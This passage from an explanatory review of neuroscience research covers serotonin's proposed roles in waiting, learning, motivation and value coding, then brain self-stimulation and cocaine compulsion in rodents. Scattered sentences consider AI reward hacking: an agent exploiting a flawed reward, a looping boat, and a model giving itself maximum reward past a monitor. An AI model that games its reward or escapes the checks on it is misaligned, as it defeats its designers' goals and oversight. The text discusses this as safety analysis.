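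Doya's original theory still fits choices between sooner and later rewards reasonably well, but it has more trouble with how long an animal keeps waiting after it has chosen. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that these are separate forms of self-control, and that serotonin in the accumbens helps only with choosing. They also raise the possibility that releasing serotonin there changes nothing overall because it activates two types of receptor that seem to have opposite effects on premature responses.

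### Waiting and working

A mouse that waits also keeps still, so serotonin might lengthen waiting by suppressing movement. The 2014 experiment provided some evidence against this, because activation did not slow mice on their way to the food site. Fonseca and colleagues also found that the effect did not extend to all movements.

Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions*, tested the idea more directly by making mice press a lever 8, 16, 32 or 64 times for delayed food. The mice didn't know how many presses a trial would take, and on some trials no number of presses earned food. Activating serotonin neurons should make mice press for longer if serotonin raises the discount factor, but press less if it suppresses movement. If it suppresses movement, inhibiting the neurons should also make them press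 more.

The results matched neither prediction. Activation made all eight mice wait longer in the usual waiting task, but it did not significantly change how long they pressed or how many times. A more sensitive analysis of only the presses before the mouse first checked for food found that activation made mice press slightly less and more slowly. This hints that activation suppresses pressing, but inhibiting the neurons in other mice did not increase pressing. Inhibition did shorten waiting, and it made mice leave sooner after their last press.

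When no food came, mice kept pressing the lever for about 49 seconds but waited for only about 15 seconds in the waiting task. Pressing might distract mice from the delay or be rewarding in itself. However, food also took longer to earn in the lever task, so the mice may have learned to expect longer delays there.

The lever results conflict with an earlier foraging experiment, in which activating serotonin neurons made mice poke their noses more persistently for water. Taira and colleagues suspect that the stronger, more synchronized stimulation in that experiment released dopamine, which would make poking rewarding. But Fonseca and colleagues found no rewarding effect in mice of the same genetic line. Giving up also led to a longer delay in the lever task, where mice had to wait at least 20 seconds for another trial, than in the foraging experiment, where they could reach the next site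 in about 3 seconds.

Serotonin's effect on movement also depends on the situation. In experiments that Doya and colleagues review, activating raphe serotonin neurons made mice move less in an open arena but struggle more when held up by the tail. If serotonin simply suppressed movement, it would not have both effects. Confidence that food is coming explains the waiting experiments better than suppressed movement does, but it does not explain why the same mice did not work longer for food.

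### Learning from each outcome

In another theory, serotonin changes the learning rate. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Iigaya and colleagues (2018), which Doya and colleagues summarize. Mice searched for rewards that came only some of the time. They often repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched after one that had not. After a long gap between trials, however, their choices reflected a longer history of outcomes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Stimulating raphe serotonin neurons made the mice learn faster, but only with these long gaps.

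Serotonin might have no visible effect at short gaps because the mouse is already learning as fast as it can. If it always repeats a choice that won and abandons one that lost, only the last outcome matters, which is like having a learning rate of 1. Another possible explanation is that two separate systems guide choice and serotonin affects only the slower one.

The brain would also need some way to decide when to learn faster. Grossman and colleagues (2022) linked serotonin to the uncertainty an animal has come to expect, finding that activity in raphe serotonin neurons reflects an accumulation of recent reward prediction errors. Yu and Dayan gave acetylcholine a similar role.

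Suppose an option pays 1 on 90 percent of trials. An animal that has learned its value expects 0.9, so its errors are usually +0.1 and occasionally −0.9. The average size of these errors, which such a signal would measure, is 0.18. If the option paid 1 on only 60 percent of trials, the average would be 0.48, and the animal should be more inclined to attribute a loss to chance.

On this account, extra serotonin could signal that errors are normal and so make the animal learn more slowly. But the mice in the stimulation experiment learned faster. The theory could perhaps explain either outcome, since an animal that knows its predictions are unreliable might give new evidence more weight. An experiment to decide between these versions would have to vary both serotonin activity and how noisy the rewards are.

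Yogesh and Keller (2025), in *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex is modulated*, looked for an uncertainty signal outside reward learning. They recorded from serotonin fibers in the brains of four mice running on a ball in front of a virtual corridor. In one condition, the mouse's running moved the corridor. In another, the corridor replayed earlier movement regardless of what the mouse did, so the mouse could not predict what it would see.

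The serotonin fibers did not respond when the corridor briefly froze while the mouse was running, either in the visual cortex or in a movement-related area further forward. This suggests that serotonin does not signal individual errors. Noradrenaline fibers do respond to individual mismatches. Over longer periods, however, the serotonin fibers in the visual cortex were more active when the corridor was unpredictable. The difference in the movement-related area was similar but not significant. Yogesh and Keller compared only moments when both the mouse and the corridor were still, which rules out a direct response to either one moving.

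A slow signal of how predictable the world has been could help set a learning rate. Yogesh and Keller speculate that serotonin plays this role in the visual cortex, but they did not measure learning or manipulate serotonin. Unpredictable surroundings may instead have made the mice more alert, since the fibers' activity followed pupil size more closely than running speed. Or the mice may have found losing control of the corridor unpleasant, and serotonin may have risen with their relief whenever they stopped.

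One causal result gives the learning-rate theory some support, but it is unclear whether serotonin should raise or lower the rate. Even if the theory is right, a learning-rate signal based on serotonin would not expose a model that always gives itself the maximum reward, because the model would soon learn to predict that reward and its prediction errors would vanish.

### How readily animals pursue rewards

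A third possibility is that serotonin adjusts how willing an animal is to go after rewards as its surroundings get better or worse. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey saw an offer of one to three drops of juice, with dots showing the chance of getting it. The monkey could touch a sensor and wait for the outcome, or let the offer pass and move on to the next one. The average chance of juice was 80 percent in rich periods and 55 percent in poor periods.

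The monkeys were more likely to pursue the same offer when they had recently had more juice. They also tended to accept or refuse several offers in a row. The researchers explained these runs with a model that switches between two hidden states of motivation:

chance of pursuing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(bias + weight × value of offer))

Only the bias differs between the states. If a monkey has a 50 percent chance of accepting an offer in the low state, raising the bias by 2 increases its chance of accepting the same offer to 88 percent. The states seem to reflect real changes in the animals, because monkeys in the high state also responded faster and had wider pupils.

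Brain scans showed that activity in the raphe changed when monkeys moved from the high state to the low one, but did not differ reliably between the two states. Activity in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, was higher in the high state. This suggests that the raphe helps change an animal's motivation, while other regions maintain it.

To test causation, the researchers disrupted the raphe with focused ultrasound before some sessions. Before others, they targeted the ventral tegmental area or a cortical area near the beam's path, or gave sham stimulation. After raphe disruption, recent rewards influenced the monkeys' choices less, and the monkeys changed state less often. They also spent more time in the high state than after sham stimulation, as if they had trouble losing interest when offers got worse. The drop in state changes was clear compared with sham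 stimulation but borderline compared with the cortical control.

Priestley and colleagues point out that their methods were not specific to serotonin. The raphe also contains neurons that release other transmitters, including GABA and glutamate, and ultrasound disrupts all of them. The lever experiment did target serotonin neurons, and manipulating them had almost no effect on willingness to work. But that experiment did not make the surroundings richer or poorer, so it did not test whether serotonin helps an animal adjust to such changes.

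### When people settle for less

The monkeys did not follow foraging theory, in which an animal should be pickier when rewards are plentiful because stopping for a mediocre one means missing something better. *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy* (Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in 27 people. They played a ship's captain who met treasures worth 5, 10 or 50 points, one at a time. Pursuing a treasure took about as long as meeting another one. In rich periods, half the treasures were worth 50 points, a third were worth 10 and a sixth were worth 5. In poor periods, the shares of 50-point and 5-point treasures were swapped.

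We can work out what the captain should do by counting points per unit of time, where meeting a treasure takes one unit and pursuing it takes one more:

| Treasures pursued | Rich periods | Poor periods |
|---|---|---|
| Only 50 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 50 and 10 | 15.5 | 7.8 |

The captain should therefore ignore 10-point treasures in rich periods and pursue them in poor ones. Nobody told the participants that there were two kinds of period, but they did pursue these treasures more often in poor periods. They adjusted mostly by accepting more in poor periods, and did not become significantly more likely to refuse 10 points as a rich period went on.

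Raphe activity rose when people began to accept the 10-point treasure in a poor period and fell when they began to refuse it in a rich one. Switches that did not suit the period produced no significant response. The difference between suitable and unsuitable switches was significant for acceptances but not for refusals, so the evidence for refusals is weaker.

The raphe is hard to describe as a simple brake, because its activity rose as people became willing to do more. Its activity fell as people began to refuse treasures, and also as the monkeys moved into a state of low motivation. But the monkeys' low motivation went with poor surroundings, while refusing treasures suited people in rich surroundings. In both studies, raphe activity changed with willingness to pursue rewards, rather than responding in a fixed way to good or bad times.

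The human study is correlational, and its scans cannot separate serotonin neurons from neighboring cells, so the measured activity may even come from cells that inhibit serotonin neurons. Priestley and colleagues suggest testing whether drugs that act on serotonin change people's policies.

Adjusting willingness in this way could make a bad reward function harder for an artificial agent to escape. A boat that earns points steadily in a lagoon is in a rich environment, as measured by its own reward, so the captain's rule would make it less willing to leave for a modest reward at the finish line.

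### Time and resources

In their 2021 review, Doya and colleagues try to connect patience, learning and action by suggesting that serotonin originally signaled how much time and how many resources an animal had. Serotonin is made from tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs light, and its levels are higher by day than at night and in summer than in winter. Early organisms might have used the signal to decide whether to grow or save energy, and different parts of the brain could later have adapted it for different functions.

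An animal with plenty of time can wait, explore and plan further ahead, while one that is short of time should act quickly, take risks and rely on habits. Doya and colleagues list 15 such contrasts, from metabolism to social behavior. They list both greater patience and greater confidence in reward under "more time", so the idea fits the waiting experiments whichever of the two explains them.

Learning speed fits less well. An animal with more time can learn gradually and average over many outcomes, so the list pairs more time with a lower learning rate. If serotonin signals more time, stimulating serotonin neurons should have slowed learning after long gaps, but it sped learning up. The list also pairs more time with relying more on evidence and less on prior beliefs. In the waiting model, serotonin has nearly the opposite effect, because it keeps the mouse hopeful as evidence against food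 builds up.

Doya and colleagues call their proposal a conjecture and acknowledge that many observations do not fit it. A test would need to vary how much time or food an animal has, keep the reward on offer the same, and measure whether serotonin activity changes with it. None of the experiments on waiting, learning or foraging did quite that. The foraging studies came closest, but they made the surroundings richer by changing how often good rewards appeared, so they could not separate the effect of available resources from the effect of expected rewards.

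## Can one theory explain what serotonin neurons do?

Theories that link serotonin to patience, learning speed and willingness to act rely largely on experiments that switch serotonin neurons on or off. Recordings of these neurons during ordinary learning are just as puzzling, and in a 2015 commentary on such recordings, Dayan and Huys wrote that serotonin's many meanings "elude simple theories". Many of the neurons fire at a cue that predicts reward and again at the reward, but many also fire at punishments. They respond more strongly to a surprising reward than to an expected one, but surprise does not strengthen their response to a punishment. Their background firing also changes slowly as an animal goes through good and bad periods.

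Harkin, Grossman and colleagues nevertheless propose a simple theory in *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, a 2023 preprint of work that *Nature* published in 2025. They think serotonin neurons represent value, the total future reward an animal expects, in a form that exaggerates changes in it. The University of Ottawa, which led the work, calls this a "prospective code for value".

### A value signal that exaggerates change

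Many neurons fire less readily once they have been active for a while, which neuroscientists call adaptation. Harkin (2023), in *Making Sense of Serotonin Through Spike Frequency Adaptation*, built a model of the dorsal raphe from measurements of its cells and found that adaptation there is unusually strong. It makes the neurons respond largely to how fast their input is changing. The theory adds that the input is value:

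firing = (1 + A) × value − A × running average of recent firing

A is the strength of adaptation, and firing cannot go below zero. Suppose A is 2 and value has been steady at 1, so firing and its running average are both 1. If value jumps to 2, firing rises to 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. The running average then catches up, and firing settles at 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2. Firing therefore equals value in the long run, but bursts at first whenever value rises suddenly.

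Now suppose value falls from 1 to 0. The formula gives 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, so the neuron goes silent. If value stays at 0 for long enough, the running average falls to 0 too. When value then returns to its original level of 1, firing overshoots to 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3, three times its usual rate, before it settles back at 1.

In their simulations, Harkin and colleagues set A to 3 and gave the running average a time constant of one second. A burst fades faster, with a time constant of about a quarter of a second, because the burst itself raises the average.

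The dopamine prediction error also includes a change in value, so the two signals should look alike when a promising cue appears but differ afterward. Dopamine neurons return to their resting rate once nothing new is happening, whereas serotonin neurons should stay more active for as long as the animal expects a lot of reward.

### How one rule could explain several responses

When a cue signals that water will arrive in two seconds, value jumps, so the neurons should fire a burst. Firing should then settle, climb gently as the water gets closer, and drop while the animal drinks, because less and less reward is left to expect. Harkin and colleagues point out that this drop appears in several published recordings, although the experimenters had seldom measured it.

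Researchers had turned away from value theories mainly because of how serotonin neurons responded to punishments. A neuron that simply represented value should go quiet when something bad happens. In Harkin and colleagues' model, the neuron does go quiet while the animal expects or endures the punishment, then fires a burst when the punishment ends and value climbs back to normal. If the punishment is brief, an experimenter could easily mistake this rebound for a response to the punishment itself. Some earlier recordings found that the activity came at the end of a punishment. In others, the neurons that responded most to reward cues also tended to respond most to punishments, which is consistent with one mechanism producing both responses.

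The model also explains why surprise increases the response to rewards but not to punishments. If a cue comes first, the neuron has already fired its burst and adapted by the time the water arrives. If the water arrives without warning, the full burst coincides with it and looks like a larger response to reward. The burst after a punishment comes from the recovery in value, which is about the same whether or not the animal had a warning. If serotonin represented surprise, unexpected punishments should also produce larger responses, but experimenters did not find them.

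Background firing between trials should represent the value of trials still to come. How much it does so depends on the animal's time horizon, which is −1 divided by the natural logarithm of its discount factor per second:

value between trials ÷ value just before reward = horizon ÷ (average wait + horizon) × e^(−time from cue to reward ÷ horizon)

Suppose the average wait between trials is 10 seconds and the reward comes 2 seconds after the cue. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the horizon is about 9.5 seconds and value between trials is 39 percent of its peak. With a factor of 0.4, the horizon is about 1.1 seconds and value between trials is under 2 percent of its peak. An experimenter could test this by lengthening the delay between cue and reward. Once the delay exceeds the animal's horizon, the burst and plateau should turn into a ramp, and background firing should stop following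 how good the session is. Experiments with longer delays have sometimes, but not always, found ramps.

*Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* (Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida, 2015) provides separate evidence that the neurons follow value. Across 23 neurons, cues for reward produced the most firing on average, neutral cues less, and cues for punishment the least. If the neurons represented salience, meaning an event's importance whether good or bad, cues for punishment should have produced more firing than neutral ones.

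### The test on 37 neurons

Harkin and colleagues then reanalyzed the recordings behind Grossman's uncertainty theory, which cover 37 serotonin neurons in five mice. After an odor cue, the mouse had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of receiving water, and this chance changed without warning every 20 to 70 trials. If the neurons represent value, they should fire more when recent trials have been rewarded. But because serotonin neurons seem to learn values over hundreds of trials, a run of five rewards should raise firing by only about 0.05 spikes per second, from a background of about 2.5.

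Eight of the 37 neurons changed their firing significantly with recent reward, compared with about two expected by chance. Two neurons fired significantly less after rewards, which could well be chance. The clearest result came from the seven neurons that fired a distinct burst at the odor. All seven were more active when recent trials had brought more water, and the effect was significant in four of them.

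Many of the other neurons hardly responded to the task, so Harkin and colleagues also averaged the firing of all 37. They fitted each theory to some of the data and tested it on the rest. The value theory explained about 75 percent of the variation in average firing over the course of a trial. Models of reward, surprise or plain value did much worse. The closest competitor, a surprise signal with adaptation added, explained 64 percent. Harkin and colleagues reject it partly because the fitted version no longer behaved as a surprise signal should. They also had to write the equations for the competing theories themselves, since the originals made no precise predictions about firing. Supporters of those theories might have written them differently.

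The comparison with uncertainty is easier to interpret. A 20 percent chance of water and an 80 percent chance are equally uncertain, but the second is worth four times as much. A neuron that represents uncertainty should therefore fire alike in those two conditions and differently at 50 percent, while one that represents value should fire more as the chance rises. Average reward predicted firing better than variability did, and the relation with variability was significant in only four neurons. Harkin and colleagues, including Grossman, who also co-wrote the original study, checked that study's estimates of uncertainty. In 26 of 28 sessions, the estimates followed the chance of reward more closely than its variability. The neurons that seemed to encode uncertainty may therefore have encoded value.

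However, none of these trials involved punishment, so the theory's most striking success, explaining punishment responses, depends on simulations that resemble other people's published results.

A follow-up from the Ottawa group, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, looked at the same 37 neurons between trials and found another difficulty, that a neuron following value can look like one following thirst. Mice become less thirsty as they drink, and a slow average of past rewards can drift over a session in much the same way. In an analysis that allowed each neuron to follow value, thirst or neither, about half appeared to follow value and about 40 percent thirst, with wide margins of error for both. Reviewers noted the small sample. The follow-up also found that the neurons averaged rewards over roughly 100 trials, or 10 to 20 minutes, while the mice's licking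 before the water depended mostly on much more recent rewards. So even if these neurons represent value, mice apparently use a different estimate from one trial to the next.

### What other brain regions could do with it

The theory describes when serotonin neurons fire but not what their signal does. Harkin and colleagues offer two possibilities. Other regions might add up the signal over time, which would undo the exaggeration and recover the original value. Slow receptors and the gradual build-up of serotonin outside cells could do the adding. Adaptation would then simply let the brain transmit value with fewer spikes. Alternatively, the connections to other regions might also adapt, leaving only the rate at which value changes. That rate is part of the prediction error, so serotonin might help dopamine neurons compute that error.

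Neither reading explains the effects on behavior. Activating serotonin neurons makes mice wait longer for a reward, but in other experiments inhibiting them made mice slower to abandon a source that had run out. Harkin and colleagues speculate that serotonin might support a primitive rule that Oliver Selfridge devised to describe how bacteria find food. The rule is to continue while value is rising and try something at random when it falls.

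A value signal would be a poor safeguard in reward design, because an agent computes value from the reward it already has. If a model always gave itself the maximum reward, its prediction errors would disappear, but a signal like the one in this theory would stay high, and an outside monitor could read it. However, an honest agent that had mastered an easy task would produce the same reading.

### Serotonin release in the dorsomedial striatum

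A neuron's firing doesn't fully predict how much serotonin it releases, because mechanisms at the ends of its fibers also control release. In *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, Spring and Nautiyal (2024) measured release directly in the dorsomedial striatum, using a sensor that glows when serotonin binds to it. This upper part of the striatum helps animals learn what their actions lead to.

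A shutter controlled when mice could lick from bottles holding evaporated milk at strengths from 0 to 100 percent. Serotonin began to rise about two seconds before the first lick and peaked around the time drinking began. Richer milk produced more serotonin, and plain water produced no rise. Mice also licked richer milk more, but in a statistical analysis, licking did not account for the difference in serotonin.

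If serotonin represents what milk is worth to the mouse, hunger and thirst should also affect its release. The evidence for this was weaker. Depriving mice of water for a day did not significantly increase the serotonin response to water, although mice that drank more also tended to release more serotonin. In another test, mice drank as much banana or chocolate milk as they liked for an hour. Afterward, the flavor they had drunk triggered less serotonin release than the other flavor, especially in mice that now liked it less. Spring and Nautiyal contrast this modest effect with dopamine release, which closely follows hunger and thirst. On this evidence, serotonin in this region is not an especially good candidate for a homeostatic signal.

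Serotonin rose early and rose more for richer rewards, which fits a value theory, but its timing during drinking fits Harkin and colleagues' version less well. They predict that firing drops as an animal consumes its reward, whereas serotonin stayed high during the five seconds in which mice could drink. The prediction and the measurement may be compatible, since there was still milk to come during those seconds and serotonin takes time to clear.

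The contrast is sharper with the Stanford experiments on opponency, in which serotonin fell in the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens when mice drank sugar water. In the dorsomedial striatum, it rose when mice drank milk. Both regions are part of the striatum and the two drinks are similar rewards, so a single serotonin signal broadcast everywhere could not account for both results.

*Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* reports that slow-changing serotonin levels in the prefrontal cortex and striatum were no different during a task than at rest. Brief changes in firing may not add up to a lasting change in serotonin levels.

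### Different neurons, targets and receptors

Anatomy gives further reasons to doubt that all serotonin neurons send the same signal. In research that Spring and Nautiyal summarize, raphe neurons that reach the cortex responded to rewards, while those that reach the amygdala responded to both rewards and unpleasant events. *Functional Diversity of Serotonin Neurons in the Dorsal and Median Raphe Nuclei*, a 2025 review, traces the idea of separate roles back more than 30 years, to a proposal that dorsal raphe serotonin increases anxiety but reduces panic. It concludes that the dorsal raphe contains groups of serotonin neurons with opposing functions.

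A second cluster of serotonin neurons, the median raphe, lies nearby. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which activating serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe was rewarding, but manipulating those in the median raphe was unpleasant. If these results hold up, the median raphe may be a better place than the dorsal raphe to look for a separate punishment signal. To establish that one exists, experimenters would also have to show that the neurons normally respond to punishment and that animals learn from the response.

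The same serotonin neurons can have different effects in different brain regions. Lim and Ogundele (2026), in *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo-striaterminalis circuits*, exposed anesthetized mice to a neutral, an attractive and a frightening smell. They used a drug to activate serotonin fibers in either the central amygdala or the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, while recording from both. Activating fibers in the bed nucleus helped neurons in both regions distinguish the smells while the smell was present. Activating fibers in the central amygdala helped only after the smell had gone. Suppressing them helped both during the smell and afterward, so the neurons' ability to tell good from bad does not simply rise or fall with serotonin. Anesthesia may have changed the responses, and each condition had only eight mice.

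Serotonin's effects also depend on its receptors, of which there are 14 types. In *The Serotonin 1B Receptor Modulates Striatal Activity Differentially Based on Behavioral Context*, Ng, Sharma and Nautiyal (2026) imaged neurons in the dorsomedial striatum of normal mice and mice without the 1B receptor. When mice could respond to a light at once, those without the receptor had fewer neurons become active during reward and more go quiet. When mice first had to wait three seconds, those without the receptor had more neurons active during the wait and responded too early more often. The receptor therefore seems to raise activity during reward and lower it during waiting.

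These mice lacked the receptor throughout the brain and from birth, so the cause may lie outside the striatum or in how their brains developed. The difference during waiting also faded after six sessions. Even so, the result suggests why stimulation experiments so often disagree. Serotonin's effect may depend on what the receiving neurons are already doing, even in the same region and through the same receptor.

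In fish, serotonin neurons play a role that has little to do with reward. In an experiment that Neuroscience News describes, a fish's serotonin neurons received visual input only when the fish swam, so they registered what its swimming had achieved. The serotonin they released then adjusted how vigorously the fish swam next. As in Harkin and colleagues' model, these neurons rebounded after a period of inhibition, but with every swim rather than at the end of a punishment.

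### Where the theories conflict

Many of the theories are compatible because they answer different questions. Recordings show what makes serotonin neurons fire, while stimulation experiments show what an animal does when many of them fire together, often in circumstances where they normally would not. The neurons could represent value, as the recordings suggest, while one target region uses the signal to set how long the animal waits and another uses it to adjust learning.

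Some experiments also cannot distinguish between the theories they seem to support. The mice that learned faster under serotonin stimulation may have had either a higher learning rate or larger prediction errors. A rate of 0.2 and an error of 1 have the same effect as a rate of 0.1 and an error of 2. Harkin and colleagues note that larger errors explained that experiment relatively well.

Value and uncertainty do conflict, because they are rival explanations of the same recordings. For now, value explains them better.

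The idea that serotonin neurons represent value also conflicts with the idea that they represent errors in predicting punishment. When a tone predicts a shock, neurons that represent value should fire less, because value falls at the tone, while neurons that represent errors about punishment should fire more. Cohen and colleagues' recordings favor value, but in the fear experiments that Badripour and Kim reviewed, serotonin neurons behaved more like a punishment signal. Harkin and colleagues acknowledge that their model has trouble explaining neurons that fire at cues for punishment. Separate groups of neurons may be responsible for these different results. To find out, researchers could record from the same identified neurons while an animal learns about both water and shocks, and trace where each neuron's fibers go.

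The prospective value theory best explains what many dorsal raphe neurons represent when animals learn about rewards. It probably doesn't cover the whole serotonin system, because serotonin release changes in opposite directions in two parts of the striatum. Only the punishment theory would give the brain something like a second reward, and the evidence for it comes mainly from fear experiments, where punishment is hard to separate from the tendency to freeze. The table compares the main theories, including those from the previous two sections.

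| Serotonin's proposed role | Prediction | Strongest support | Strongest contrary evidence | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes dopamine by representing punishment or negative errors | Serotonin falls with reward and rises with punishment | Serotonin falls at reward in the medial shell, and blunting this along with dopamine's rise prevents learning | Many raphe neurons fire at rewards, and serotonin rises with richer milk in the dorsomedial striatum | Opponency well supported in the nucleus accumbens; punishment errors uncertain |
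| Inhibits action | More serotonin means less movement and work | Serotonin excites striatal neurons that suppress action | Manipulating serotonin neurons barely changed lever pressing | Too simple as a general rule |
| Sets the discount factor | More serotonin favors larger, later rewards | Activating and inhibiting the raphe shifted such choices as predicted | Activation did not prolong waiting when food was unlikely | Plausible for choosing, weak for waiting |
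| Raises confidence that reward is coming | Waits lengthen most when food is likely and its timing uncertain | Mice showed this pattern | Mice did not work longer for food | Best account of waiting, with some arbitrary assumptions |
| Sets the learning rate, perhaps from uncertainty | Changing serotonin changes learning speed | Stimulation sped up learning after long gaps | Larger prediction errors could have the same effect, and firing follows value better than uncertainty | Open |
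| Adjusts willingness to pursue rewards | Raphe activity changes as surroundings get richer or poorer | Disrupting the raphe made monkeys less sensitive to recent rewards | The methods could not isolate serotonin neurons | Promising, but not yet tied to serotonin |
| Signals available time and resources | More serotonin means more patience and slower learning | Activation lengthens waiting | Stimulation sped up learning | Conjecture without a direct test |
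| Signals surprise or salience | Strong responses to anything unexpected or important | Neurons respond to both rewards and punishments, and more to surprising rewards | Surprise does not strengthen punishment responses, and cue responses follow value | Weaker than the value theory |
| Represents value and exaggerates change | Bursts when value rises, including at the end of a punishment | Best fit to the recordings of 37 neurons | Some neurons fire at cues for punishment, and thirst may explain others | Leading account of raphe recordings in reward tasks; effects on behavior unknown |

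## Do several neuromodulators protect animals against direct stimulation of reward?

Whatever serotonin neurons represent, serotonin and the other neuromodulators might still limit reward seeking. Direct stimulation of the brain is a severe test of this idea, because it rewards an animal without food, water or anything else that normally comes with reward.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

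Olds and Milner reported the first such test in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). It grew out of a chance observation. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to send brief shocks into the brain of a rat as it wandered around an open space, and he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last one. Rats would then press a lever continually just for a brief pulse to the septal area, a region of the forebrain (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

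In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. With the current off, they pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When each press delivered up to half a second of current to a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times at the most effective sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

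The rats would also endure pain for the current. Olds let them stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to reach another. He raised the shock until they refused to cross. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to reach brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated to reach food.

Some of these rats slowed down. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and other basic drives, kept pressing until they were exhausted.

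Bodily needs affected the pressing too. At some sites, hungry rats pressed more than full ones, and at others, castrated rats pressed more after an injection of testosterone. This resembles homeostatic reward, because stimulation was more rewarding to an animal in need. But stimulation does not feed a rat, so a hungry rat stays hungry however much it presses. Homeostasis limits a reward only if collecting the reward also reduces the need that makes it rewarding.

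Electric current excites any sensitive cell near the tip of the electrode, so these experiments could not show which chemicals made the stimulation rewarding. They do show that a brain with all four neuromodulators can still wirehead. Rewarding sites were also common. Of 76 electrodes that Olds and his colleagues placed throughout the midbrain and forebrain, 36 produced stimulation that rats sought and only 11 produced stimulation that they avoided.

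### Cocaine with and without a rise in serotonin

Researchers can use cocaine to study whether one neuromodulator limits the effects of another. According to NIDA's *Disruption of Serotonin Contributes to Cocaine's Effects*, cocaine blocks the transporters, which are proteins that clear away dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline after neurons release them. All three therefore build up.

Li, Simmler and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction*, studied mice with a small alteration to the serotonin transporter that stopped cocaine from binding to it. Their resting serotonin levels were normal, but cocaine no longer raised them. These mice and normal mice both learned to press a lever for an infusion of cocaine. The experimenters then added mild foot shocks over four sessions and used an algorithm to sort the mice into two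 groups by their behavior in the last two sessions. One group cut back on cocaine, and the other continued much as before.

In a second experiment, without cocaine, each lever press switched on a light that activated dopamine neurons in the mouse's ventral tegmental area. This is a modern and much more selective version of what Olds did. Some of the mice also received the antidepressant citalopram, at a dose that raised serotonin about as much as cocaine does. A third experiment, again with cocaine, removed one type of serotonin receptor from one pathway.

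| What the lever delivered | Mice | Kept going despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Normal | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Cocaine | Cocaine could not raise serotonin | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Stimulation of dopamine neurons | Given salt water | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Stimulation of dopamine neurons | Given citalopram | 4 of 26 (15%) |
| Cocaine | Controls for receptor removal | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Cocaine | No 1B receptors in one pathway | 8 of 14 (57%) |

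Differences as large as those in the first two experiments would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries, and in the third about once in fifty. The mice that persisted did not feel less pain than the others, and they had not taken more cocaine or stimulation beforehand or worked harder for it as the number of presses required rose.

The effect is large, but it does not protect against wireheading. Serotonin affected only whether punishment could still make the mice stop pressing the lever, not how readily they learned to press it or how much they pressed it before the shocks began. An artificial agent with a similar mechanism could exploit its reward until something else punished it for doing so.

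Of the mice that received salt water, 60 percent kept stimulating themselves despite the shocks, even though their serotonin systems were intact. Serotonin limited compulsion only when a drug raised its level, whether that drug was citalopram or cocaine itself. The University of Geneva's *How serotonin curbs cocaine addiction* describes this as a natural brake. The receptors are already present in the animal, but cocaine's own chemistry applied the brake.

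The prediction error theory suggests why direct stimulation of dopamine neurons might be especially hard to resist. Food causes no error once an animal fully expects it, but stimulation with light makes the neurons fire every time. If each press forced an error of +1 and the learning rate were 0.1, the estimated value of pressing would rise by 0.1 each time without limit, reaching 5 after 50 presses and 50 after 500. Real mice evidently differ from this simple formula, since two in five gave up when they faced a mild shock.

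### How serotonin could reduce compulsion

Li and colleagues traced the effect to fibers that run from the orbitofrontal cortex to the upper part of the striatum, where they release glutamate and excite the neurons they reach. The proposed sequence has four steps:

1. Cocaine blocks the serotonin transporter, and serotonin builds up.
2. Serotonin acts on 1B receptors at the ends of the fibers, which then release less glutamate.
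3. Because the fibers excite the striatal neurons less, the connections between them are less likely to strengthen.
4. Without stronger connections, the mouse is less likely to become compulsive.

There is direct evidence for the second step. In brain slices from mice that had never had cocaine, adding serotonin weakened transmission from these fibers. A drug that blocks 1B receptors prevented this, but one that blocks the related 1A receptors did not. Removing the receptor tested whether this weakening mattered for behavior. In those mice, cocaine could still raise serotonin, but serotonin could no longer weaken transmission from the fibers. About as many of them became compulsive as mice in which cocaine could not raise serotonin.

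The fourth step also has good support. The connections were stronger in mice that persisted, whether they had worked for cocaine or for stimulation. *Pathways to the persistence of drug use despite its adverse consequences* (McNally, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers artificially changed the strength of these connections. Mice that had stopped under punishment started again, and compulsive mice stopped.

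The third step is the weakest because Li and colleagues inferred that serotonin prevents the strengthening, but did not observe this as mice became compulsive. Chance also plays a part in the process, since 11 of the 25 mice gave up cocaine even when it could not raise serotonin.

If serotonin works by preventing connections from strengthening, it may not help once they are already strong. Li and colleagues gave a drug that activates 1B receptors to mice that were already stimulating themselves compulsively. After three days of treatment, the mice were as persistent as before.

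### Rats, heroin and human trials

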